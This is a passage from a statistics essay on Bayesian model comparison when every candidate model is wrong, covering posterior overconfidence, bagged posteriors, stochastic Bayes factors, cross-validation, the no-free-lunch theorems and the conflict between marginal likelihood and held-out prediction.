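Yang and Zhu distinguish three ways the posterior can behave in large samples when candidates tie. The behaviour is "good" if the posterior probability settles at one sensible value, as it did for the narrow and wide coin candidates, which overlap at the true bias. It is "bad" if the probability keeps varying from sample to sample. This can happen when a balance is accurate but one candidate has it reading too high by some unknown amount and the other too low. Both candidates allow errors arbitrarily close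 to zero, so they end up making the same forecasts, and a confident choice between them does little harm. The behaviour is "ugly" for the two coins, where the candidates are equally wrong but make different forecasts.

### Evolutionary trees

Biologists have seen this overconfidence for decades. Many use Bayesian methods to infer from DNA which species are most closely related. Each candidate combines a family tree with a model of how DNA changes over time. The first such analysis, of five great apes, gave a biologically reasonable tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 positions in the DNA. Biologists now often print the probability of a branch only when it is below 100 percent, because most are 100. Yet researchers can get conflicting trees for the same species, each with very high probability, when they switch from DNA to the proteins it encodes or change the model of evolution.

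To test whether ties between wrong models could explain this, Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species that all split from one ancestor at the same moment. They let some positions change faster than others, but analysed the data with a model in which all positions change at the same rate. They compared the three trees that pair the species off, all of which are equally wrong. One tree got more than 99 percent of the posterior probability in 8 percent of the simulated data sets with the shortest sequences and in 97 percent of those with the longest.

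They then simulated data from a tree in which two pairs of species had separated shortly before each pair split. Every candidate still used the wrong model of evolution, but the one with the true tree was now slightly closer than the others to the process that generated the data. With 10,000 positions, the true tree got less than 1 percent of the posterior probability in 25 percent of the data sets, although longer sequences would eventually have favoured it.

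One proposed remedy is to add the tree with a simultaneous split to the candidates, like adding a fair coin to 0.2 and 0.8. This resolves the tie, but biologists may not find a simultaneous split plausible, and the results become very sensitive to the prior. Yang and Zhu acknowledge that a Bayesian could blame the user for leaving out the true model. That is a fair description of the cause, but it doesn't help biologists much, because they still have no true model to add after three decades of work on models of evolution.

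### Resampling the economy and the brain

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for the same problem in two influential published analyses. One was a 2007 study by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, whose model of the economy is the starting point for many central bank models. It describes seven economic time series as the result of seven kinds of shock, such as changes in technology. Smets and Wouters compared a base version with eight variants, each with one parameter fixed at a specific value. One variant, M3, had a posterior probability of 0.99, and the base version had 0.01.

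Oelrich and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate how much these probabilities would vary between data sets. The bootstrap makes new data sets by drawing from the original one with replacement. They drew blocks of consecutive periods to preserve the dependence between periods, and repeated the comparison on 1,000 such data sets. In 35 percent of them, one model had a probability above 0.99, but which model it was varied among five. In many, a variant called M7 had a probability above 0.90. The exercise shows that a modest change in the data could have produced equally strong support for a rival, but it does not prove that M3 was the wrong choice. Smets and Wouters used the base version in the rest of their paper.

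The other analysis used brain scans to study how three regions interact when people hear intelligible speech. The aim was to find which region or regions receive the sound signal first, and the published analysis gave region P a probability of 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 subjects, a noticeable share of the new data sets conclusively supported region A instead, and few gave inconclusive results.

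To find out what causes such swings, they derived the variance of the log Bayes factor for two linear regressions that assume the same known noise variance σ²:

Var(ln BF) = r × ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/σ² + (r²/2) × ‖H₁ − H₂‖²

Here r is the real noise variance divided by the assumed variance. The vectors μ₁ and μ₂ are the candidates' best approximations to the true averages of the observations, and ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between them. The last factor measures how much flexibility the candidates do not share. With a weak prior and unrelated predictors, it is close to the number of predictors that appear in only one candidate.

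Suppose an outcome depends equally on two unrelated variables, and each candidate includes only one of them. The candidates are equally wrong, so the expected log Bayes factor is zero. If there are 100 observations and the candidates' best approximations typically differ by half a standard deviation of the noise, the log Bayes factor has a variance of 26. Its standard deviation is then 5.1 nats, and a result one standard deviation from zero favours one of the candidates by about 160 to 1. If the real noise variance is twice the assumed one, the variance of the log Bayes factor rises to 54, and the odds at one standard deviation rise to about 1,550 to 1.

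The variance depends on how far the candidates are from each other, and only indirectly on how far they are from the truth. The formula therefore implies that a short list of very different models is especially likely to produce overconfident probabilities, which makes it risky to follow the common advice to choose such a list to represent uncertainty fairly. A dense set of similar models is safer. The Smets–Wouters variants look similar, since each differs from the base version in only one parameter. However, Oelrich and colleagues explain in a version of the theorem for several time series that small differences can still matter if they affect combinations of the series whose real variability the models underestimate.

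### Averaging over resampled data

The bootstrap can also help fix the problem. In *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2020) develop a method that biologists had tried in the early 2000s. The investigator draws M observations with replacement from the N originals, calculates the posterior model probabilities, repeats this about 100 times and averages the results to get the bagged posterior.

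For the coin with 55 heads in 100 tosses, the ordinary posterior odds are a million to one for 0.8 over 0.2. About 82 percent of resampled data sets of 100 tosses contain more than 50 heads, and about 5 percent contain exactly 50, so the bagged posterior assigns 0.8 a probability of about 84 percent.

Huggins and Miller prove that when two wrong candidates are equally close to the truth, the ordinary posterior probability of either one tends to 0 or 1, each with probability one half. If each bootstrap dataset is as large as the original (M = N), the bagged probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If M grows more slowly than N but faster than √N, the bagged probability converges to one half. They recommend M = N^0.95 by default, which is 79 when N is 100 and about 6,300 when N is 10,000. They recommend N^0.75 if the candidates are badly wrong and there is plenty of data.

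Bagging also helps when one candidate is better. If the expected log Bayes factor is twice its standard deviation, the ordinary posterior strongly favours the worse candidate in about 1 in 50 large samples. With M = N, the bagged posterior gives the worse candidate more than 90 percent probability in about 7 in 100,000.

Huggins and Miller tested the method on DNA from 13 whale species and a hippopotamus, using five models of evolution. For each model, they found the smallest set of trees with 99 percent of the posterior probability and checked how much these sets overlapped. Under the ordinary posterior, the simplest model's set barely overlapped with any of the others, so its near-certain conclusions contradicted theirs. Under the bagged posterior, every pair overlapped, typically by 30 to 50 percent.

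The method requires about 100 times as much computation, its theory covers only independent observations, and its probabilities are less extreme than they need to be when one of the candidates is true. It also loses coherence, because the average no longer follows from a prior by Bayes' rule. I think that loss is reasonable when the alternative is a coherent probability of 99.9999 percent for one of two equally bad candidates. But a bagged probability of 50 percent could mean that two candidates are hard to distinguish, whether both are good or both are bad.

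Huggins and Miller use a separate index to detect misfit. If a model is right, bagging with M = N should double the posterior variance of its parameters in large samples, and a larger increase suggests that the ordinary posterior is overconfident. The index is one minus the ratio of this doubled variance to the actual bagged variance. In the drug trial with an assumed standard deviation of 10 mmHg and a real one of 20, bagging would multiply the variance by five instead of two, so the index would be 0.6. They suggest 0.3 as the threshold for concern.

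### Asking what each candidate would have produced

*Stochastic Bayes factors* (Egidi and Ntzoufras, 2026) uses the Bayes factor itself to look for misfit. The investigator fits both candidates, simulates many new data sets from each, and calculates the Bayes factor for every simulated data set. This gives a distribution for each candidate, showing the Bayes factors to expect if that candidate were true. A candidate is "compatible" if the observed Bayes factor is not in the extreme tails of its own distribution. It is "dominant" if nearly all the Bayes factors in one of the two distributions favour it. The procedure looks for a candidate that is both.

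This shows that both coins are wrong. If the bias were 0.8, 100 tosses would produce about 80 heads, and the Bayes factor would be around 4⁶⁰ in favour of 0.8. The observed factor of 4¹⁰ is enormous on any verbal scale of evidence, but it is far too small for a coin with a bias of 0.8, which would produce 55 heads or fewer only about once in 70 million samples. The observed result is even less likely with a bias of 0.2. Neither candidate is compatible with the data, and Egidi and Ntzoufras treat this pattern as a sign that the true model may not be on the list.

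The same method fails for the coin that gave 60 heads followed by 40 tails. The Bayes factor between the narrow and wide candidates depends only on the number of heads, and both fitted candidates usually produce about 60. The observed value of 4.8 is therefore unremarkable under either, although neither can explain the order of the tosses. A stochastic Bayes factor is in effect a posterior predictive check whose chosen feature of the data, T, is the Bayes factor, so it can detect only misfit that changes the Bayes factor.

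The simulations in the paper include similar failures. Egidi and Ntzoufras generated data from a fifth-degree polynomial and compared a straight line with a cubic. Both models were wrong, but the cubic was compatible and dominant, so the procedure selected it without a warning. In another simulation, the true model failed the compatibility test even though the log Bayes factor favoured it by 57 nats. Some false alarms are unavoidable, since any threshold for "extreme" will sometimes exclude the true model. Egidi and Ntzoufras acknowledge that the procedure also uses the same data to fit and judge the candidates, and suggest that a future version could fit them on one part of the data and test them on the rest.

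## Comparing candidates by how well they predict unseen data

Another way to compare models is to fit the candidates on one part of the data and test them on the rest, as Egidi and Ntzoufras suggest. The investigator then ranks the candidates by how well they predict observations that were not used to fit them, instead of estimating the probability that each candidate is true.

### The argument for ranking by prediction

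The case for doing this has four steps:

1. There is a best possible procedure for forecasting new cases, but nobody can use it, because it requires knowledge that nobody has.
2. Each candidate, once fitted to the data, also gives a procedure for forecasting new cases. That procedure approximates the best one, well or badly.
3. The candidate's expected loss on new cases, minus the expected loss of the best procedure, measures how bad the approximation is.
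4. The candidate's average loss on held-out data estimates its expected loss, whether or not any candidate is true.

The investigator doesn't have to believe that any candidate is true to compare them this way. A straight line through the storm data can't be the true curve, but it still forecasts wind speeds, and anyone can measure the loss of those forecasts. This avoids Vassend's puzzle about giving a positive probability to a claim one is certain is false. In *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026) also aim to choose the candidate whose forecasts have the best expected score under the true distribution, even if every candidate is misspecified.

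The third step depends on the choice of loss. Vehtari and Ojanen prefer a loss designed for the application (*A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, 2012). They cite a health-policy problem where the loss combined the accuracy of mortality predictions with the cost of collecting the data. When investigators can't quantify such costs, they usually choose log loss, which heavily penalizes a model for assigning low probability to what actually happens.

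With log loss, a few extreme observations can decide the comparison, as the faulty instrument readings did. Choi and colleagues propose fitting and comparing candidates with a score that limits how much one badly predicted observation can count. In large samples, the winner is then the candidate closest to the truth by a different measure of distance from the one used with log loss.

### Two meanings of "optimal"

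The "best possible procedure" in the first step could mean either forecasting with the true distribution, or writing down one's complete beliefs about everything that bears on the data and updating them by Bayes' rule. For a coin with a bias of 0.6, forecasting with the true distribution means announcing 0.6 before every toss.

A prior involves infinitely many probability statements, and Jewson points out that no investigator has time to work them all out for a particular problem. Investigators instead use working priors and likelihoods that approximate the ones they would ideally use. He adds that this makes sense only if the resulting posterior is not too different from the ideal one, which is faithful to the investigator's beliefs. Those beliefs may themselves be far from the truth.

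Suppose the investigator with the Beta(90,10) prior sees 10 heads in the first 20 tosses of a fair coin. The investigator's updated probability of heads is 100/120, or 0.83, while a rival candidate with a uniform prior gives 0.5. Under the investigator's own beliefs, the 0.83 forecast has the lower expected loss, at 0.45 nats per toss against 0.69. On further tosses of the actual coin, however, its average loss is 0.99 nats, while the rival's is still 0.69.

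Held-out tosses come from the actual coin, so they will favour the rival. That is the right result if the aim is to predict the coin's tosses, even though the losing candidate represents the investigator's beliefs perfectly. Steinhardt's doubt about approximating a Bayesian procedure that may itself be far from the best applies only to the second meaning of "optimal".

An investigator who only wants to know what their beliefs imply does not need the held-out score. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) remark in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that performing well "is strictly speaking not even an issue" for a "hard-core" subjective Bayesian, who cares only about coherence.

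Vehtari and Ojanen are also wary of the first meaning. They think statisticians should use the idea of a true distribution to study how methods behave, not to build methods, because any calculation that involves the true distribution has to replace it with an estimate from data. A held-out score estimates closeness to the truth from a limited sample, so it can be wrong.

### Why the unknown entropy does not matter

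The third step has an apparent flaw. To find a candidate's shortfall, the investigator must subtract the expected loss of the best procedure, which is the entropy of the true distribution, and nobody knows that. For a true distribution p and a forecast q,

expected log loss of q = entropy of p + KL(p, q)

The entropy does not depend on q, so it is the same for every candidate and cancels when the investigator subtracts one candidate's loss from another's. Take a coin with a true bias of 0.6 and two candidates that always announce 0.5 and 0.7:

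| Forecast for heads | Expected log loss | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6931 | 0.6730 | 0.0201 |
| 0.7 | 0.6956 | 0.6730 | 0.0226 |

The forecast of 0.5 is better by 0.0024 nats per toss, and an investigator can estimate this difference without knowing any figure in the last two columns. The same cancellation occurs with every proper scoring rule, with a different divergence in place of KL.

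Such a small difference is hard to detect. If 60 of 100 held-out tosses are heads, 0.5 scores higher than 0.7 by a total of 0.24 nats, but with 61 heads, 0.7 scores higher by 0.60 nats. Because one toss can reverse the ranking, the number of held-out cases is very important.

The difference between two candidates' held-out scores also doesn't show how far either falls short of the best possible forecaster. Always announcing a probability of 0.5 gives a log loss of 0.6931 nats per toss on any coin. If the coin is fair, nobody can do better. If it is Dawid's sticky coin, a forecaster who knew this would lose only 0.50 nats per toss. A held-out comparison, like a Bayes factor, therefore ranks the candidates without establishing that the best one predicts well.

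### Hold-out, k-fold and leave-one-out

A candidate's score on its own training data does not show how well it predicts unseen data. Nearest-neighbour classification, for example, labels a new case by majority vote among the k most similar past cases. With k = 1, it makes no errors on its training data because every case is its own nearest neighbour, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it usually overfits dramatically.

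The simplest remedy is hold-out validation:

1. Split the observations into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Fit every candidate to the training set, which gives each one a posterior and a predictive distribution.
3. Record each candidate's log loss on each held-out observation.
4. Average these losses and keep the candidate with the lowest average.

*Cross-Validation vs Bayesian Model Comparison*, a LessWrong essay, describes how a machine-learning class might compare two models of a die. One model gives every face the same probability, and the other learns the frequencies from the data. Both train on the first 80 percent of the rolls and predict the remaining 20 percent, and the class keeps whichever predicts better.

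The result of a single split depends partly on which observations are held out. K-fold cross-validation reduces this dependence by dividing the data into k parts of roughly equal size, usually about ten. With ten parts, the investigator holds out the first, fits the candidates to the other nine and scores them on the first, then repeats this for each other part. This gives each candidate one score per observation, always from a posterior that did not use that observation. The investigator then averages each candidate's scores. Each posterior uses only about 90 percent of the data, so the scores tend to be slightly worse than the full data would give.

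Leave-one-out cross-validation takes this to the limit by making each part a single observation. The score of candidate M on n observations is

−(1/n) × Σ ln p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, M)

where y₋ᵢ means all the observations except the i-th. For the coin that gave 60 heads in 100 tosses, this is easy to work out for the wide candidate. Removing one head leaves 59 heads in 99 tosses, so Laplace's rule gives the missing head a probability of 60/101. Removing one tail leaves 60 heads in 99, and the missing tail has a probability of 40/101. The average loss is 0.683 nats, compared with 0.681 for the narrow candidate and 0.693 for the fair one. The wide candidate now beats the fair one, although its marginal likelihood was slightly lower.

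With 10,000 observations, leave-one-out requires computing 10,000 posteriors for each candidate. Vehtari and Ojanen describe a shortcut that requires only one. The investigator draws many parameter values θ from the posterior for the full data and weights each by 1/p(yᵢ | θ), which undoes the influence of observation i. The probability of the missing observation is approximately one divided by the average of 1/p(yᵢ | θ) over the draws. For a missing head under the wide candidate, the exact average of 1/θ over the full posterior is 101/60, so the shortcut gives 60/101 again. In harder problems, a few draws can have very large weights, which makes the approximation unreliable.

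### The data as a stand-in for the truth

Many people regard cross-validation as a non-Bayesian method, but it also has a Bayesian interpretation, which Vehtari and Ojanen develop from the work of Bernardo and Smith. A Bayesian chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Here the action is to forecast with candidate M, and the utility is the logarithm of the probability that M gave to the new observation ỹ. The expected utility is

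U(M) = ∫ ln p(ỹ | D, M) × p*(ỹ) dỹ

where p* is the distribution that the investigator expects the new observation to follow. Where p* comes from depends on which of the three cases the investigator is in.

In the M-closed case, p* is the average of the candidates' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For the three coin candidates, this average gives heads a probability of 0.583. The wide candidate comes closest, with 0.598, followed by the narrow one, with 0.599. So an investigator who believes that one of the candidates is true, and must forecast with a single candidate, should choose the wide one, even though it has the lowest posterior probability. The best candidate to forecast with is not necessarily the one most likely to be true, although here the gain over the narrow candidate is only 0.00006 nats, too small to matter in practice.

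Choosing the most probable candidate is correct if the utility is instead 1 for picking the true candidate and 0 for picking any other. Yao (2019) explains in *Bayesian Aggregation* that this is the utility behind selection by Bayes factor. This utility gives no credit to a false candidate that forecasts almost perfectly.

In the M-complete case, p* comes from the full belief model, such as the engineer's airflow simulation. In the M-open case, the investigator has no p*, so they treat the observed data as draws from the unknown distribution and replace the integral with an average over those data. A candidate's forecasts would look too good if they were assessed on observations used to fit it, so the investigator leaves each observation out of the fit when using it as ỹ. The result is the leave-one-out formula with the sign reversed. Yao describes this as relying on the candidates to make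 the forecasts while assuming as little as possible when assessing those forecasts.

Predictive comparison still requires some assumptions. *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* (2018) calls it vital that the observations are conditionally independent, because otherwise the investigator cannot reuse them as draws from the distribution of future data. *Some Bayesian predictive approaches to model selection* warns that arguments for predictive optimality can mislead if they simply replace the true distribution with the observed one, and gives an argument by Bernardo and Smith as an example.

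For example, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.99 has a 37 percent chance of giving 100 heads in a row. If it does, a candidate that is certain of heads gets a perfect leave-one-out score, although its true expected loss is infinite. Most investigators would distrust this score because they know that coins can land tails, but the score doesn't take that knowledge into account.

### Does a coherent Bayesian discard data?

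Bayes' rule conditions on everything the investigator has observed. Someone who has seen 100 tosses but forecasts from only 80 of them is ignoring evidence, and a Bayesian may object that a coherent person would never do this.

The objection is partly a misunderstanding, because the investigator sets data aside only to choose a candidate and can then fit the chosen one to all the data, as in the procedure Wolpert (2020) describes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* The marginal likelihood is a product of one-step-ahead forecasts, so it also scores forecasts that use only part of the data. Fong and Holmes prove that the marginal likelihood is formally equivalent to cross-validation averaged over held-out sets of every size.

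The more serious complaint is that Bayes' rule already determines how to weigh the candidates, and held-out scores give them different weights. An investigator with a complete belief model should accept this complaint. She can use that model and all the data to calculate each candidate's expected loss, without holding any data out. Vehtari and Ojanen add that she need not select a candidate at all if she is happy with her belief model, though a simpler model might be easier to use or explain.

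An investigator without a complete belief model has no full set of beliefs for Bayes' rule to update. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, note that the strict Bayesian position assumes beliefs are stated with perfect precision, and that even its modern founders doubted this. Bruno de Finetti wrote that any opinion is "only vaguely acceptable", and Leonard Savage wrote of an "aura of vagueness" around many probability judgements. If a working prior only roughly represents the investigator's beliefs, updating it exactly does not give the exact consequences of those beliefs.

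Cross-validation need not expose the investigator to a Dutch book either. Any rule for forecasting each toss from the previous ones defines a probability distribution over whole sequences, as long as the investigator settles on the rule in advance. Suppose the candidates always announce 0.5 and 0.7, and the investigator uses whichever has the lower loss so far, starting with 0.5. For the first two tosses, this gives the following probabilities:

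- heads, heads: 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35
- heads, tails: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15
- tails, heads: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- tails, tails: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

These probabilities add up to one, so an investigator who uses them to price all bets on the two tosses is coherent. But heads followed by tails is less probable than tails followed by heads, so the tosses are no longer exchangeable under these forecasts. This is awkward because exchangeability is the usual reason for trusting a cross-validation score. An investigator who firmly believes that the order is irrelevant, and can write down a prior that expresses everything else they believe, should use that prior. The loss of exchangeability is a much weaker objection when the investigator can't write down such a prior.

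### The no-free-lunch theorems

Computer scientists have questioned whether past predictive success is evidence of anything. In the 1990s, Wolpert and Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged evenly over all possible worlds.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each time whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Any rule for predicting each morning from the earlier ones makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is right half the time.

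Wolpert applies the result to two scientists with the same list of learning methods. One uses cross-validation and chooses the method with the lowest error, while the other uses "anti-cross-validation" and chooses the method with the highest. The theorem covers both scientists because each follows a rule that turns data into predictions. Averaged over all possible worlds, anti-cross-validation does as well as cross-validation on cases outside the training data. Wolpert concludes that nobody can justify cross-validation without an assumption about how the methods on the list relate to the world, and says that nobody has formalised that assumption. But he finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation, and observes that scientists never argue about this assumption, though they argue about almost every other prior.

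Sterkenburg and Grünwald first object to the even average. If all eight histories are equally probable, then after two tasty mornings, or even a thousand, the next is still as likely to be bad as good. An even average therefore assumes that the past carries no information about the future, which makes all methods equally good because there is nothing to learn.

Wolpert answers that he uses the even average only as a mathematical tool. He argues that showing the real world does not fit an even distribution does not justify any particular method, because there are many uneven distributions over worlds, and the two scientists do equally well when averaged over all of them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this makes the same unsupported assumption again, now about distributions over worlds. They are right that Wolpert needs a reason to treat all these distributions alike, and he does not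 have one. His weaker claim, that logic alone cannot guarantee that a method will work, still holds.

Their other reply is that cross-validation never promised to work in every world. It needs a list of methods as well as data, so the fair test is how well it does with the list it gets. They prove a guarantee of this kind for a simple version, in which the investigator fits m methods to the first half of n cases and chooses the one with the fewest errors on the second half. If E is the expected error rate on a new case, then

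E(chosen method) ≤ E(best method on the list) + √(ln m / n)

This holds for any true distribution, as long as the cases are drawn independently from it. With 10 methods and 1,000 cases, the chosen method's expected error rate is at most 4.8 percentage points above that of the best method trained on the same half. With 1,000 methods and 10,000 cases, it is at most 2.6 points above. Under the same conditions, the error rate of anti-cross-validation approaches that of the worst method on the list. A similar bound for log loss needs further assumptions, such as a minimum probability for every outcome, because log loss, unlike the error rate, has no upper limit.

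Wolpert objects that such guarantees take the true distribution as fixed and average over the data sets it might produce, whereas an investigator has one data set and does not know the true distribution. The investigator needs the expected error given that data set, and calculating it requires a prior over possible worlds. This is correct, and an investigator who has such a prior should use it. In the M-open case nobody has one, and a guarantee that holds for every true distribution is more useful than an expected error calculated from a prior that the investigator doesn't believe.

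The guarantee still depends on the list of candidates. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) distinguishes a justification relative to a model, which learning theory can provide, from an absolute one, which it can't. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that choosing the list and assuming that the cases are independent raise the general problem of induction again. For the coin that gave 60 heads followed by 40 tails, the leave-one-out scores of the fair, wide and narrow candidates don't depend on the order of the tosses. The narrow candidate therefore still scores best unless the investigator thinks of adding the change-point candidate.

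## Why marginal likelihood and held-out prediction can disagree

For the coin that landed heads 60 times in 100, the fair candidate had a slightly higher marginal likelihood than the wide one, but the wide candidate had a slightly lower leave-one-out loss. With more parameters and more data, the two scores can disagree much more.

### A fair die with 100 faces

Suppose a computer simulates up to 10,000 rolls of a 100-sided die. The die is either fair or biased so that half the faces have probability 1/200 and the other half 3/200. The investigator compares two candidates. The fair candidate gives every face a probability of 1/100. The flexible candidate starts with a uniform prior over all possible sets of face probabilities and is updated on the rolls. If a face has come up k times in n rolls, the flexible candidate gives it a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 100) on the next roll, an extension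 of Laplace's rule.

When the die is biased, the two scores agree. After 10,000 rolls, the flexible candidate typically leads by about 1,100 nats in log marginal likelihood and by about 1,260 nats in total leave-one-out loss. When the die is fair, they behave very differently:

| Rolls of a fair die | Fair candidate's average lead in log marginal likelihood | Fair candidate's average lead in total leave-one-out loss |
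|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 nats | 12 nats |
| 1,000 | 78 nats | 44 nats |
| 10,000 | 187 nats | 49 nats |

The first lead grows by about 114 nats with each further tenfold increase in the number of rolls, while the second levels off just below 50 nats.

The flexible candidate forecasts a fair die badly when it has little data. After 100 rolls, some faces have come up three times and others not at all, and its expected loss on the next roll is 0.12 nats higher than the fair candidate's. After 10,000 rolls, the difference is only 0.005 nats. The marginal likelihood includes the losses from all these early forecasts, while leave-one-out cross-validation scores only forecasts based on all the rolls but one. More rolls mean more leave-one-out forecasts, but the flexible candidate's extra loss on each one shrinks in proportion, so its total extra loss on them hardly changes.

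Someone who only wants to predict further rolls can ignore the early mistakes, because both candidates now make nearly the same forecasts. The mistakes matter more to someone who wants to learn about the die itself, because two candidates can agree about every future roll and still differ about something else an investigator could check. If the fair candidate is true because the die is symmetrical, measuring the die with calipers should confirm the symmetry, whereas the flexible candidate implies nothing about the die's shape.

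This is a good reason to care about the marginal likelihood, but the 187 nats overstate the evidence for perfect symmetry. Under the flexible candidate's uniform prior, the most common face has an expected probability of about 5 percent and the rarest about 0.01 percent. The rolls are mainly evidence against dice that irregular. The fair candidate would lead by only about 10 nats after 10,000 rolls against a candidate whose prior typically puts each face's probability within about 10 percent of 1/100.

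### Cross-validation with every amount of training data

A theorem by Fong and Holmes shows exactly how the two scores are related. Leave-p-out cross-validation holds out every possible group of p observations in turn, fits the candidate to the other n − p, and averages the log probabilities of the held-out observations, each forecast separately. Write S(p) for this average. Then

ln p(D | M) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)

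The proof averages the one-step-ahead log probabilities over all possible orders of the data, which leaves their sum unchanged. In a random order, the forecast made when p observations remain uses a random set of n − p observations to predict one of the other p, so its average log probability is S(p).

For the sequence heads, tails, heads, the wide candidate's average loss per held-out toss is 0.693 nats when all three tosses are held out, 0.868 when two are, and 0.924 when one is. These add up to 2.485, which is the negative natural logarithm of the sequence's marginal likelihood, 1/12.

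Leave-one-out uses only S(1). The last term, S(n), uses no training data, so it depends entirely on the prior. Fong and Holmes point out that 10 percent of the terms come from forecasts that use, on average, less than 5 percent of the data. They question judging a model by such forecasts, especially if the investigator chose a vague prior to limit the prior's influence.

Their remedy is to start scoring only after the first several points, which leaves out the terms with the least training data. They tested this on 100 points scattered around a straight line, comparing a constant, a line and a quadratic. When the coefficients other than the intercept had a prior standard deviation of 100, the marginal likelihood favoured the constant over the true line by 2.0 nats. When scoring started after 10 points, the line beat the constant by about 3 nats (rescaled to 100 points), with a similar lead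 for prior standard deviations of 0.3, 1 and 100.

Starting to score later makes the models harder to tell apart. With the widest prior, the line's rescaled lead over the quadratic was 1.4 nats when scoring started after 10 points, 0.4 after 50 and 0.2 after 90. A quadratic fitted to plenty of data from a straight line is almost straight, so the two models' late forecasts barely differ. Fong and Holmes suggest several default starting points, but the investigator has to choose one. They also acknowledge that the method is no longer fully coherent.

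### Testing a prior or choosing a trained model

Lotfi and colleagues argue that people often use the marginal likelihood for the wrong purpose. It measures how well a model predicts the observed data under its prior, which is appropriate for comparing fixed hypotheses, such as whether general relativity explains Mercury's orbit. Someone choosing a model to use after training needs to know how well its posterior will predict new data, and it can do this very well even if the prior was poor.

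Marginal likelihood and held-out prediction disagree in an example with 100 noisy points drawn from a curve made of nine sine and nine cosine waves. One model included all nine frequencies and the other only the first three. Both had standard normal priors on the sizes of the waves, although the true waves got much smaller at higher frequencies. The nine-frequency model fitted the curve far better, yet the three-frequency model had the higher log marginal likelihood, 53.8 against 28.9. On average, the larger model predicted better once it had seen more than 50 points, but its early predictions were so poor that the marginal likelihood favoured the smaller model until there were 297 points.

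Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the first m − 1 forecasts:

Σ ln p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, M), for i from m to n

When Lotfi and colleagues trained on 85 of the 100 points first, this score favoured the nine-frequency candidate by about 17 nats. The score is closely related to Fong and Holmes's method and to the intrinsic Bayes factor. Lotfi and colleagues think the marginal likelihood correctly measures how well the prior predicts the data, so they don't regard its sensitivity to the prior as a fault. Their example supports this view, because the nine-frequency candidate had the best marginal likelihood as well as good forecasts when they replaced the standard normal priors with ones that matched the true sizes of the waves.

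They also compared 25 neural networks of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images to be sorted into 10 and 100 categories. The networks' weights had normal priors with a precision (one divided by the variance) of 100, 0.1 or 0.001. The choice of precision had little effect on accuracy on test images, but the marginal likelihood ranked the networks in roughly the order of their accuracy only at a precision of 100. As the precision fell, the correlation between the two rankings became increasingly negative. The conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively with accuracy at both high and low precisions, although the largest convolutional networks, which were overconfident, fitted this pattern less well.

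These results are weaker evidence against the marginal likelihood than they look, because nobody can compute it exactly for networks this large. Lotfi and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution around one good setting of the weights. They show that this can be very inaccurate when many different settings fit equally well. In a simple example with a periodic posterior, widening the prior left the true marginal likelihood roughly constant while the approximation kept falling. The approximation also heavily penalises networks with many weights. It could therefore account for some of the negative correlation. The example with sine and cosine waves doesn't have this problem.

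Investigators also use the marginal likelihood to set hyperparameters, the numbers that determine a prior's shape. Lotfi and colleagues simulated 100 data sets from smooth random curves whose length scale, which controls how quickly they vary, was 4. The marginal likelihood consistently overestimated the length scale, especially with fewer than 20 points, which made the fitted curves too smooth. The conditional marginal likelihood had the same bias in this simulation. For models that combine such curves with a neural network and have many hyperparameters, setting the hyperparameters by the conditional marginal likelihood gave better predictions when training sets were small, but the advantage disappeared as the sets grew.

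Other researchers dispute the broader conclusion. *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, an essay in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, challenges the paper's assumptions and evaluation, and in particular questions how useful the conditional marginal likelihood is in deep learning. Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, observes that "maximise likelihood" is ambiguous when there are several data points. One can score held-out points separately, as cross-validation does, or jointly, with each forecast using the points before it, as the conditional marginal likelihood does. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores can disagree when a network is overconfident.

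*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defends the marginal likelihood with PAC-Bayesian theorems, which put an upper limit on a model's expected loss on new data. One such limit falls as the marginal likelihood rises, so a high marginal likelihood gives some guarantee about prediction. Lotfi and colleagues had already argued that a model with a low marginal likelihood may still predict well, because the limit is then loose. The guarantee also assumes that the investigator fixed the model before seeing the data. It weakens as the investigator compares more models, and disappears if the investigator searches a continuous range of priors for the highest marginal likelihood. It also applies to the average loss of individual parameter values drawn from the posterior, which can be much higher than the loss of the forecast that averages over them. The primer describes the debate as "far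 from concluded", partly because the marginal likelihood often works well in practice.

### Which prior each score selects

Even with unlimited data, the two scores generally lead to different choices of prior. Watanabe (2022) explains why in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*. If the likelihood is fixed and well behaved, the hyperparameter with the lowest leave-one-out loss converges to the one with the lowest average loss on new data, while the hyperparameter with the highest marginal likelihood generally converges to a different value. This holds even if the likelihood is wrong for every parameter value.

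A coin with a bias of 0.9 shows the difference. The investigator uses a Beta(a, a) prior, which is symmetric around 0.5, and chooses a. In large samples, maximising the marginal likelihood amounts to choosing the prior with the highest density at the best-fitting parameter value. The density at 0.9 is highest when a is 0.65, which gives a prior that favours very biased coins.

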